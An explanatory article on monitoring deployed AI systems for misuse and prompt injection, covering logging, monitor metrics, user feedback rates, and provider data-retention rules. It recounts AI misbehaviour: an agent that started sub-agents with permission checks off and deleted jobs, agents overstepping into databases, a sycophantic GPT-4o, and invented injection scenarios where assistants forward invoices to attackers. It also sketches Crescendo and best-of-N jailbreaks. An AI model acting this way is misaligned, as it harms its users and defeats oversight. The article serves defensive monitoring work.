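# Monitoring deployed AI systems for misuse and manipulation

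## What does it mean to monitor an AI system's behaviour?

Monitoring an AI system's behaviour means watching what people ask a deployed system and what the system reads, writes and does, to find misuse and manipulation. Security teams do most of this work. They distinguish it from infrastructure monitoring, which checks whether the service runs by tracking uptime, response time, error rates and load.

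Infrastructure monitoring is the older practice, and it catches many problems in conventional software. A payroll program follows paths its programmers wrote, so a fault has a fair chance of making a request fail or slowing a server. A language model that helps a fraudster, or follows instructions an attacker planted, usually does so quickly and without an error. Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* says that uptime and error rates are poor indicators of quality and reliability in AI systems. The same input can lead to different behaviour between runs, so there is no single correct path to compare a run against.

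### The parts of a deployed system

The central part of an AI system is a model, here a large language model, which is a program that takes in text and produces text. It acquires its abilities through training on a very large body of writing. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train these models and sell access to them. A model's context is everything it receives before it produces its next output, including the user's question, instructions from whoever built the application, the conversation so far, documents the software looked up, and results from other programs. Inputs to a conventional service have a fixed format and known bounds, as Microsoft notes on its security blog, whereas the software around a model assembles the model's input from these pieces for each run.

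A model can also produce a tool call, which is a structured request to search the web, open a file or send an email. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, making tool calls and acting on the results. If an employee tells an agent to book a meeting room, it might read a calendar, query the booking system, find the room taken, try another and send the invitations. A trace is the ordered record of that run, including every message, tool call and result.

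Much of the trouble arises because a language model takes in instructions and data as a single stream, as Microsoft explains in its guidance on threat modelling (working out in advance who might attack a system and how). Conventional software treats text from outside as data, but a language model receives the builder's rules, the user's request and the text of a stranger's web page in the same context, and may act on any of them.

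### Misuse and manipulation

One of the questions in threat modelling is who the adversary is, and the answer separates the two things that behavioural monitoring looks for.

In misuse, the adversary is the user, who gets the system to help with something harmful or forbidden. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps, designed to defraud the people who signed up, whose operators had used the company's Claude models. The user is whoever sends the requests, even if someone else pays for them. In another of Anthropic's cases, intruders stole a company's API key (the secret string that lets a program call the model) and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. This was misuse even though the account was legitimate, because the intruders were giving the instructions.

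In manipulation, someone other than the user steers the system. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The manager has done nothing wrong, and may never find out if the assistant complies. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker places instructions in content the system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user.

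Distinguishing misuse from manipulation matters in practice because the evidence for each is in a different place. A team looking for misuse studies the requests and the accounts that send them. In manipulation the user's request is innocent, so the team has to examine what the system read and whether its actions fit what the user wanted.

Some failures involve no adversary. Microsoft distinguishes malicious misuse from accidental misuse, which includes relying too heavily on wrong answers or using a system for something it was never designed to do. Agents also sometimes exceed their users' intentions without being prompted to. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a monitoring service meant to catch both deliberate misuse and agents that overstep in this way, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal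 database. Such a break-in can look much the same in a trace whether or not someone ordered it, so monitoring built for adversaries tends to detect both kinds.

### Where the subject sits among other kinds of monitoring

"Monitoring" covers a great deal besides security. The most systematic attempt to sort it comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that develops technical standards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST publication of March 2026 with the number AI 800-4, drew on three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers. They arrived at six categories:

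- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operational:** does the service stay steady across its infrastructure?
- **Human factors:** is the output good, and is the system transparent to the people who use it?
- **Security:** is the system safe against attacks and misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

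Behavioural monitoring, as the term is used here, belongs mainly under security, and infrastructure monitoring corresponds to the operational category. The fit is loose, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. For example, they put breaches of a provider's terms of service under compliance, although the case their workshop participants raised, people adapting models to generate child sexual abuse material, is clearly misuse. Their sample questions for the security category concern models that scheme or deliberately underperform, rather than people who misuse them.

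Functionality monitoring overlaps with both operational and security monitoring. An outage is an operational problem, and it also means that the system has stopped working as intended. An agent that obeys a planted instruction has stopped doing the job its owner gave it, so a routine check on whether agents complete their tasks properly could catch the attack by accident. The same measurements often serve both security and functionality purposes. Microsoft suggests tracking how much text a system processes and how many documents it retrieves, since a change may point to unauthorised use or to a new version of the model. Functionality checks are much weaker against misuse, because a model that writes working code for a fraudulent dating app would pass them.

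### An attack in which nothing breaks

Microsoft illustrates the gap between the two kinds of monitoring with a scenario involving two agents, one that handles a user's email and one that does research on the web. The email agent sends the research agent to find some information. The research agent fetches a page that contains hidden instructions and passes the content back. The email agent treats the content as trusted input because it comes from another part of the same system, and forwards confidential documents to people who should not have them.

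No request fails, no component reports an error and no alert fires. The table shows what each kind of monitoring would record, assuming the company keeps full traces.

| Step | Infrastructure monitoring | Behavioural monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Email agent sends a query to the research agent | One internal request, normal response time | The user's original request and the query derived from it |
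| Research agent fetches the web page | One successful page load | The page's address and full text, hidden instructions included, marked as coming from an untrusted source |
| Research agent returns its findings | One successful internal response | The text handed over, and whether the "untrusted" mark went with it |
| Email agent forwards the documents | Emails sent, no errors | Which files went to which recipients, and under whose permissions |

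Every entry in the middle column is accurate, but none would prompt anyone to look further. The explanation is in the right-hand column, spread over several rows. The email agent normally sends email, so the last row might look routine unless somebody notices the recipients. The decisive step is the handover, where text from an unknown website starts to look like text from a colleague. To see this, a team needs a record of provenance, meaning where each part of the context came from and how far to trust that source. The choice of what to record matters because a log of only the user's request and the final reply would omit the handover.

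The scenario is invented, and Microsoft sells monitoring tools of the kind its post recommends. But the mechanism is sound, because nothing in it depends on a fault that an uptime check could register. Infrastructure figures can still help a security team. A thief running large jobs on a stolen API key may well increase usage, and Microsoft lists peaks in usage among the possible signs that someone is misusing an agent. But a peak can have many innocent causes, and forwarding a single email doesn't produce one.

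### How to describe a monitor's performance

A record helps catch problems only if a person or another system examines it. Popular AI systems handle too much for people to read everything, so companies use monitors. A monitor is a second system that reads a trace, or the model's internal state, and scores how suspicious it is. Cases that score above a chosen threshold are flagged, which may lead to a block, an alert or a human review.

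Four terms help describe how well monitoring works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, which is what an analyst sees when reviewing alerts. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, which depends on the users and attackers, not on the monitor.

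People often confuse recall, the share of misuse a monitor catches, with precision, the share of its alerts that are real. A monitor that flagged every conversation would have perfect recall but be worthless, because its precision would be no better than the base rate, the share of all conversations that involve misuse. Precision is also easy to confuse with the false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that are flagged. A buyer can't work out from a false positive rate of one per cent alone what share of alerts will be real, because that also depends on the base rate. When misuse is rare, most alerts can be false even from a good monitor.

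Recall is the hardest of the four to measure in live use because it requires knowing which cases the monitor missed. Researchers usually measure it on test sets where they planted the harmful cases.

### Who can see what

A monitor can only score what its operator has access to, and the relevant information is split among several parties. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the developers and hosts of AI models have only partial information about how people use those models.

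The provider is the company that trains the model and, in the simplest arrangement, runs it on its own servers. It receives the full context of every request and can compare traffic from thousands of customers, so it is best placed to notice one group working through many accounts. It knows much less about individuals, because a builder (a company that makes an application on top of the model) may send all its users' requests through one account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore encourages, but does not require, builders to attach a scrambled identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person without learning their name.

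The builder knows its own users, the instructions it wrote, the documents its software retrieved and what each tool call did, but it can't see what those users do elsewhere. In the two-agent scenario, the security team at an organisation whose staff use the application is most likely to know that a recipient should not receive the files. That team may have little insight into a product bought from someone else, and it has none into the AI services that employees use through personal accounts, a problem that participants in the NIST workshops raised. A single company can be in both positions, so *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, lists controls for internal use separately from those for products offered to outsiders. Both lists include regular monitoring of interactions with the model.

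Cloud resellers complicate this division because they can, in effect, take over the provider's role. Many businesses get models through Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS. AWS says the companies that made the models have no access to customers' prompts or the logs there. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days, runs automated checks, and may have its staff review flagged items. AWS does not share the content with Anthropic.

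Privacy agreements let the customer see still more of what monitoring finds, and the provider less. Providers want to keep traffic for a while because some misuse shows only across many requests, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default retention period of at least 30 days for the company's most capable models. Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot accept that. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with systems in which software, rather than the provider's employees, examines the stored conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a scheme, previewed in August, in which the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar design, in which the data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage and flags go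 to the customer's staff. Anthropic's service, which Pogorelec covers, entered public beta in November 2026. Its alerts contain no prompts or responses, so the customer's analysts must check their own records to find out what happened.

These arrangements also shift some of the work to customers. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its ordinary abuse logs responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Some customers want to inspect traffic themselves anyway. The Next Web's *Anthropic built an inspection layer that lets enterprises block sensitive data* reports on a feature that sends every prompt and tool result through the customer's own screening server before Claude receives it.

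Monitoring depends on the operator of the machine running the model being willing to watch. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. A company that hosts such a model for its own staff can still log how they use it. But when the person running the copy is misusing it, no provider, builder or security team sees the requests. One participant in the NIST workshops called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Providers' published counts of misuse leave this activity out, and users can switch to an open-weight model the same day a provider bans them.

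## Why do misuse and manipulation go unnoticed and unreported?

Even with the records, somebody has to realise that a particular case is misuse or manipulation. Users often report ordinary software faults, such as a page that won't load, without being asked. They have much less reason to complain when they get a fluent answer on time.

### Failures that look like successes

Web services report the outcome of each request with a status code. The code 200, or "OK", means that an answer was delivered, whether or not its content is correct. According to LeadDev's *Your incident response wasn't built for AI* (2026), an opinion piece for engineering managers, a language model has no way to signal that it is wrong, so its wrong answers also come back with a 200. In one example from the piece, an application looks up documents before answering. The search returns documents that are barely relevant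 to the question, the model still writes a confident answer from them, and the trace records every step as successful.

Permissions don't help much either. For example, a manager's email assistant might find a planted instruction to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. The assistant is allowed to read the invoices because the manager is, and it is allowed to email outsiders because that is part of its job. An ordinary access check only compares each action with a list of allowed actions, so it allows both regardless of who prompted the email. The assistant can then deliver the summary the manager asked for, and nothing is wrong with the run except that it also served the attacker's purpose.

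In cases of misuse, the record may not even show the user's purpose. A request for some warm, flirtatious opening messages could come from a novelist, a shy person or the operator of a fake dating app. In *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, Skumanich and Kim (2026) argue that uses which look benign individually may point to misuse only when viewed together, for example when the same invented persona persists across many conversations. Theirs is a position paper with no data, but the basic point needs little, because when the harm lies in what the user does with the text afterwards, no single answer will contain it.

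Averages hide these cases too. The LeadDev piece describes a hypothetical fault that affects 3 per cent of requests, all from one group of customers, and shifts the overall quality score by less than its normal fluctuation. An attack on one company's inboxes would probably make up far less than 3 per cent of a provider's traffic.

### Who could complain, and why they seldom do

The misuser is often the only person who sees the harmful output, and it is what they wanted. If they press the thumbs-down button, it is probably because the model refused. Feedback from misusers would therefore tend to point to cases where the safeguards worked.

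Victims of misuse have good reason to report it but usually can't report it to the model's provider. Someone defrauded through a dating app, for example, has seen only the app. They have no account with the provider and no feedback button, and they probably can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the messages. They may go to their bank or the police, but their report won't identify a conversation that the provider could look up. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose schemes that would take reports from anyone a system affects, including people who never used it, such as patients or loan applicants. They know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. Even if one existed, each report would have to name the system involved, which fraud victims often couldn't do.

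A manipulated user has a feedback button, but sees what looks like a normal answer. Research on ordinary errors gives some idea of how often users question a bad answer. *WaLLM* (2025) studied a question-answering chatbot on WhatsApp and checked a sample of its answers to 96 early users. About 9 per cent were unacceptable, meaning inaccurate or out of date in a way the user couldn't recognise. Nearly two-thirds of these drew no correction, rephrased question or request for a new answer, which the study counted as signs of doubt. Most of these unquestioned answers came well into a person's use of the service, so early experimenting doesn't explain them. The sample was small (roughly thirty bad answers, with a few heavy users asking most of the questions), but these errors were accidental, and an attacker can design errors to escape attention.

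People may even prefer the answers that mislead them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated classifier on more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution story or scripting a message to a partner. These conversations got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those where users had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users had acted on the model's words or judgements against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. No outside attacker was involved, and the researchers couldn't see how the same people would have rated a better answer. Still, the pattern suggests that people mark an answer down once they see the damage, which a well-made manipulation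 hides.

Employees are better placed, since they know what their assistant is supposed to do and may notice when it does something else. But AI systems often stray from their task even when nobody is attacking them. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about their use of AI chatbots, and ten described the system gradually losing track of the original goal. Some also complained that it did more than they had asked. An agent that has obeyed a hidden instruction can look the same, so an employee who has seen many harmless lapses has little reason to suspect an attack. The interviewees mostly dealt with problems by repeating the request, starting a new chat, switching to another model or doing the job themselves. These workarounds let people finish their work without alerting a security team.

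An employee who suspects a problem may not know whom to tell. At the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on, one participant asked where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security vulnerability, and said the answer was still unclear. Staff who use AI through personal accounts may also stay silent because a report would reveal that they had broken company rules. A report made inside the company can go unhandled because no team is responsible for it. The LeadDev piece describes a common split in which the product team chose the model, the platform team answers the alarms, and neither is responsible for the quality of the output. The company must also decide whether to tell the provider or the public, and participants in the NIST workshops said that organisations have few incentives to report incidents.

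### How often people give feedback

The clearest measurement of how often people rate AI answers comes from *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), which studied the logs of 372 Google software developers. They had about 6,300 conversations with a coding assistant over nine weeks. Each answer had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which the developers used on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6 per cent) and in 2 per cent of conversations. The developers were technically skilled and used the tool regularly, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the low rate. Nam and colleagues attribute it to people having little motivation to interrupt their work.

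Counting typed feedback as well as clicks raises the figure, but not by much. *Feedback by Design* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations that found feedback in just under 4 per cent of them, much of it as vague as "wrong". *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in only 1.25 per cent of user messages and notes that satisfied users often just end the conversation. Silence is therefore hard to interpret, because a user who leaves may have been happy, may have given up, or may have been manipulated without knowing it.

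Suppose a malicious web page manipulates an assistant in ten conversations, and users rate 2 per cent of conversations regardless of what happens in them. The chance that at least one of the ten gets a rating is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. That chance passes one half only when the attack reaches 35 conversations, and the rating might still be a thumbs-up. A fault that affected 100,000 conversations would get about 2,000 ratings. Feedback at these rates can therefore reveal problems that affect many people, but an attacker who wants one company's documents may need to manipulate only a few conversations.

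Asking people more often is the obvious remedy, but their answers are hard to trust. A participant in the NIST workshops said that users tend to ignore automated requests such as pop-up surveys, or that only unhappy users respond. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence of a bias in the other direction. In that study, an AI interviewer questioned people about a chat they had just finished. Many gave a perfect five when asked for a score, but their answers to the interview questions implied a wider spread, with a good number of low marks. A team can't simply correct for both biases, because their relative strength will depend on how and when it asks.

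Better design helps with some of the obstacles. Rao and colleagues cite Dai and colleagues for two of them, that reporting can be too burdensome and that people may not know they can do it. Four of the five less experienced interviewees in *Feedback by Design* had not known they could give feedback. Sharma and colleagues then built a chat interface that helps people put their objections into words, and in a trial with 20 participants it produced more and better feedback than the standard ChatGPT interface.

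Another option is to infer feedback without asking users for it. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of the developers' follow-up messages, which gave a positive or negative signal on about 8 per cent of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons did. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75 per cent of the cases checked. But a better form and a mood detector both depend on the user noticing a problem, and Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a user may be satisfied with a plausible but subtly wrong answer.

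### Two cases where users did speak up

Two well-documented incidents from 2025 show the uses and limits of user signals. In one, a company's own training changes made a model worse, and software bugs caused the other, so neither was an attack.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model generally did well on the company's standard tests, and ratings and usage from a small group of users who tried it before the full launch suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were positive. The update had also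 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals, which OpenAI believes probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday, after two days of watching early usage and user feedback, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Dai and colleagues credit much of this speed to public complaints on social media. They say the problem was unusually likely to go viral because it affected all kinds of users and anyone could produce a funny or alarming screenshot. They contrast it with Reddit accounts from around the same time of people sinking into delusions over weeks of conversation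 with ChatGPT, which led to no comparable public response. They offer this explanation partly as conjecture, and the second problem was also harder to fix. Prompt injection has more in common with the Reddit cases, because it affects few people and most of them have no screenshot to post.

Anthropic's users noticed problems that its tests missed. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse between early August and mid-September. The first, introduced on 5 August, at first sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a different purpose. Some users complained early in the month, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. A routine change on 29 August made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent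 of Sonnet 4 requests. By then persistent complaints had led the company to investigate. It deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints were hard to interpret because the three bugs had different symptoms, one of which was occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The misrouting also tended to affect the same users repeatedly, so a few people had serious problems while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules limited when engineers could read conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. A complaint therefore both alerted engineers to a problem and gave them access to evidence they might otherwise have been unable to see.

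The Anthropic case should worry anyone who hopes to catch attacks through user complaints. A fault that affected nearly one in a hundred requests to a popular model went on for weeks before the complaints stood out, even though nobody was trying to hide it. Some attacks may be easier to catch because they prompt more specific complaints. Investigators would need many complaints like "Claude seems worse lately" before they could act, but they could start from a single message like "Your assistant has just sent me another company's invoices."

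### What reports are good for

User reports are most valuable for problems that nobody thought to test for. Dai and colleagues make this case using older reporting systems, including VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination proves little, since people also get it for other reasons. Analysts look for conditions that appear more often than expected, and for patterns in who is affected. With Covid-19 vaccines, later analysis of the reports helped show that the added risk of heart inflammation was concentrated in younger men. A security team could treat complaints about an AI agent in a similar way. If three unrelated employees reported that their assistants misbehaved after reading the same web page, the team would have a strong lead, even if each employee had assumed it was a glitch.

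User reports help only if someone collects them in one place and can connect them to the traces. In a post on incident response, Microsoft lists a spike in user reports among the signals to watch, along with unusual outputs and unexpected behaviour after an update. It warns that many organisations have not set up their AI systems to capture such signals, and that their defenders may first learn of an incident from social media or customer complaints. Microsoft considers neither an adequate early warning. A gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first.

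Speed is the lesser problem, though, because faster reporting would still miss most of the cases that matter here. People who misuse a system won't report themselves, their victims can rarely reach the provider, and manipulated users can report only what they notice. User reports therefore can't be the main way to detect these cases, and an absence of complaints is weak evidence that all is well. In the example of the booby-trapped web page, none of the ten affected conversations would receive a rating about four times out of five.

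## What has to be recorded, and who may read it?

Users report few of these cases, so a security team depends on what the system logged at the time. Questioning the model afterwards won't fill gaps in the log, because the model retains nothing from a finished run except what somebody stored. A web page that contained a planted instruction may also have changed by the time anyone checks it.

### The records and the questions they answer

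Microsoft advises builders to log prompts and responses, the sources of retrieved material, the tools a model called and the arguments it passed to them, and the permissions in effect. It also advises them to log everything else in the model's context, including their own instructions. The table adds the model's version and settings, and lists the question each record answers.

| Record | Question it answers |
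|---|---|
| Prompts and responses | What did the user ask for, and what did they get? |
| System instructions (the builder's standing rules for the model) | What did the builder want the system to do? |
| Model version and settings | Did behaviour change because someone changed the model? |
| Retrieved content, with its source and a trust label | What else did the model read, and who could have written it? |
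| Tool calls with their arguments | What did the system do, with which files and recipients? |
| Permissions in force | On whose authority could it do that? |
| Account identity | Whose account or credentials sent the request? |
| Conversation identifier | Which other requests belong to the same episode? |

According to Microsoft, prompts and responses are often the earliest sign of a new kind of attack, because they show it before defenders know what pattern to look for. Records of tool calls need to include the arguments, which are the details the model fills in, such as an email's recipient and attachments. Without them, the log shows only that an email assistant sent an email, which is normal behavior. Permissions need to be recorded when the agent acts, because they can change afterwards. An administrator who suspects an attack will probably cut the agent's access at once, and the settings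 page will then show the new permissions instead of the ones the attacker used.

The conversation identifier is easy to overlook. Conventional monitoring usually links the records of a single request, but some attacks span many requests. In the Crescendo attack, the user moves towards a forbidden answer through a series of harmless-looking questions. Microsoft therefore recommends using one identifier for the whole conversation and, for agents with a memory, keeping the link for as long as the memory lasts. Otherwise, an instruction that an attacker plants in an agent's memory on Monday could take effect in a new conversation on Friday, and nothing in the log would connect the two.

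### One run, logged twice

The log below is an invented example in which a manager asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email, and one message contains a planted instruction. Its header would give the conversation identifier, the manager's account, the model version and the assistant's permissions, which here are to read the manager's mailbox and files and to send email.

| Entry | Time | Event | Source | Trust label |
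|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:10 | Standing instructions: help the user with email and documents | Builder | Trusted |
| 2 | 09:02:10 | Request: summarise this morning's email | Manager | Trusted |
| 3 | 09:02:12 | Tool call: read messages received since midnight | Model | – |
| 4 | 09:02:13 | Tool result: nine messages, the sixth of which asks for last month's invoices to go to address A | Mailbox; the sixth message came from an unknown outside sender | Untrusted |
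| 5 | 09:02:16 | Tool call: find last month's invoices | Model | – |
| 6 | 09:02:18 | Tool call: email 14 files to address A | Model | – |
| 7 | 09:02:21 | Reply: a summary of the nine messages | Model | – |

An analyst can trace address A back to entry 4, where it first appears in a message from a stranger. Neither the manager nor the builder mentioned it. This doesn't prove that the message caused the email, because the log records what the model had read, not which sentence it acted on. But it is hard to believe that the model came up with the same address by itself. The analyst also knows to warn the finance department about 14 specific files and search other mailboxes for the same sender.

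Now suppose that the application pastes everything into one block of text before sending it to the model, and logs only the finished block.

| Entry | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:13 | Text sent to the model, containing some standing instructions, a request to summarise email, a request to send last month's invoices to address A, and a lot of other text |
| 2 | 09:02:16 | Tool call: find last month's invoices |
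| 3 | 09:02:18 | Tool call: email 14 files to address A |
| 4 | 09:02:21 | Reply: a summary of nine messages |

The second log still contains the attacker's words and the assistant's actions, but it doesn't show who wrote what. The manager might have asked for the invoices to go out, either for a good reason or to leak them. The builder might have written a rule that sends invoices to the company's accountants, who use address A. Or a stranger might have planted the request. The company would question the manager in the first case, do nothing in the second, and block the sender in the third. A competent attacker would make the cases harder to tell apart by writing the message the way a manager would. The analyst could look for the original email, if nobody has deleted it.

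Trust labels also have to carry over when one agent passes content to another, as in the two-agent scenario, so an agent's summary of an untrusted page needs the same label as the page.

Anthropic has had an incident with no usable record. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company found out from the deletions. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this.

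### A shared format and scattered records

A run usually passes through software from several companies, and joining up their records is much easier if they all describe events in the same way. The main effort to standardize these descriptions comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for data about running software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and labelled details. In the worked log, the assistant's search for invoices would be one span and its email another. Linked spans form a trace. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers calls to models and the work of agents, and also has rules for particular providers and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

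The conventions are useful but unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes how successive versions added details of tool calls, then MCP, then a span for retrieving documents, all of which matter to a security team. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace. As of 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release there.

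Two products can follow the conventions and still produce different records. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells the makers of existing tools that use version 1.36 or earlier not to change their default output, and to offer the newer format as an option. That keeps customers' dashboards working, but a team that combines data from old and new tools has to translate between the two formats. The builder also has to write a rule for which documents to trust and apply it each time text enters the system, because no format can supply that rule.

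Even perfectly formatted records may be stored in different places. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as one of the challenges of monitoring. In the invoice example, the builder might hold the manager's request, the provider the call to the model, and the email company the message itself. Each of the three has its own rules on access and deletion.

The records available can also differ between one provider's products. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a customer's security team collect records. For Claude Enterprise, the version that companies buy for their staff, it supplies conversations, uploaded files and the content of tool calls. According to Anthropic, it supplies no prompts or responses for the Claude Platform, on which builders run their own applications. A company that uses both could therefore read what an employee typed into Claude through the API,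 but would need its own logs to read what a customer-service agent it had built on the Platform said.

Storage periods vary too. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives six years for the Compliance API's feed of account activity and the same default for transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, but no default period for cloud sessions. Data that a model sends to an outside tool falls under the tool owner's policy, as OpenAI notes for MCP servers. Customers can collect some of these records in one place by exporting Anthropic's traces in OpenTelemetry's format to a service they choose, though this feature is still in beta. That service then keeps another copy under its own retention rules.

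### What the providers keep

Each copy may contain a patient's history, a client's contract or an employee's complaint about a manager. Microsoft says in its post on incident response that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs protect users but also reduce the evidence of what a user saw or how an attacker manipulated the system. It recommends deciding how to balance privacy against evidence before an incident occurs.

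The table gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules in late 2026 for customers who use their models through an API, which lets other programs connect to the models. Both companies offer some customers a zero-retention contract, under which the provider processes text without storing it.

| Arrangement | What happens to prompts and responses | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI keeps them in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
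| OpenAI, zero retention | OpenAI keeps none | Images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | They stay in storage that the customer controls | The same images |
| Anthropic, default for most models | Anthropic deletes them within 30 days | Up to two years if its safety systems flag them |
| Anthropic, Covered Models (its most capable) | Anthropic or the cloud company keeps them for 30 days | Up to two years if Anthropic's systems flag them |
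| Anthropic, older zero-retention contracts | Anthropic keeps none; Covered Models need special permission | Up to two years if its systems flag them |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | They go to the customer's own cloud storage | See below |

Anthropic's pages differ slightly on the default data retention for most models. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says it doesn't retain conversation content by default. The two are consistent only if 30 days is an upper limit that Anthropic rarely uses.

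Zero retention also has limits. Some features can't work without storage. Anthropic's batch processing, which runs large jobs in the background, keeps data for 29 days, and OpenAI's Conversations feature keeps it until the customer deletes it. *API and data retention* says Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even under a zero-retention contract. How this applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is unclear, because Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has reached the customer's storage. A buyer would be wise to get written confirmation that no copies are kept.

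According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, on 9 June 2026 the company began requiring 30 days' data retention for Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar ability, on every platform that offers them. Customers with zero-retention contracts had to give up that protection in at least part of their account or do without the models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that some companies, including Microsoft, restricted their own staff's use of the models.

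Anthropic gave way on data retention in early September. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention until the new system was ready. By 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026).

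The 30-day rule still applies to customers outside the new system, despite Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the requirement. Customers inside it still have to store a copy, now in their own cloud account. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) made this objection in August, before the official announcement. The change solves most of the problem for a bank that was worried about an outside company holding its files, but it helps a law firm much less if the firm wanted no copy to exist anywhere.

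### Is the text worth keeping?

Anthropic's main argument for retention is that some misuse shows only across many requests. The clearest example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A system that discards each request after checking it cannot compare it with the next. OpenAI also accepts that some history is necessary, though it disagreed with Anthropic over who should hold it and kept its zero-retention offer throughout. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes OpenAI as seeing risks that emerge over time rather than in a single exchange.

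This also protects customers, because thieves steal their API keys and use them against the same customers' systems, staff and data. According to the ai.rud.is account, Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests. The customer is the victim in these attacks and often has the most to lose, so I don't think this argument is just a provider's excuse for collecting data.

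Stored text also lets a company check for misuse after discovering that a monitor was broken. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to the same account, Anthropic did not run its blocking filters for biological weapons on traffic from outside companies that supply human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they had some 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic used a newer model to review the transcripts it had retained. It could not have done this under a zero-retention contract. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the newer model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

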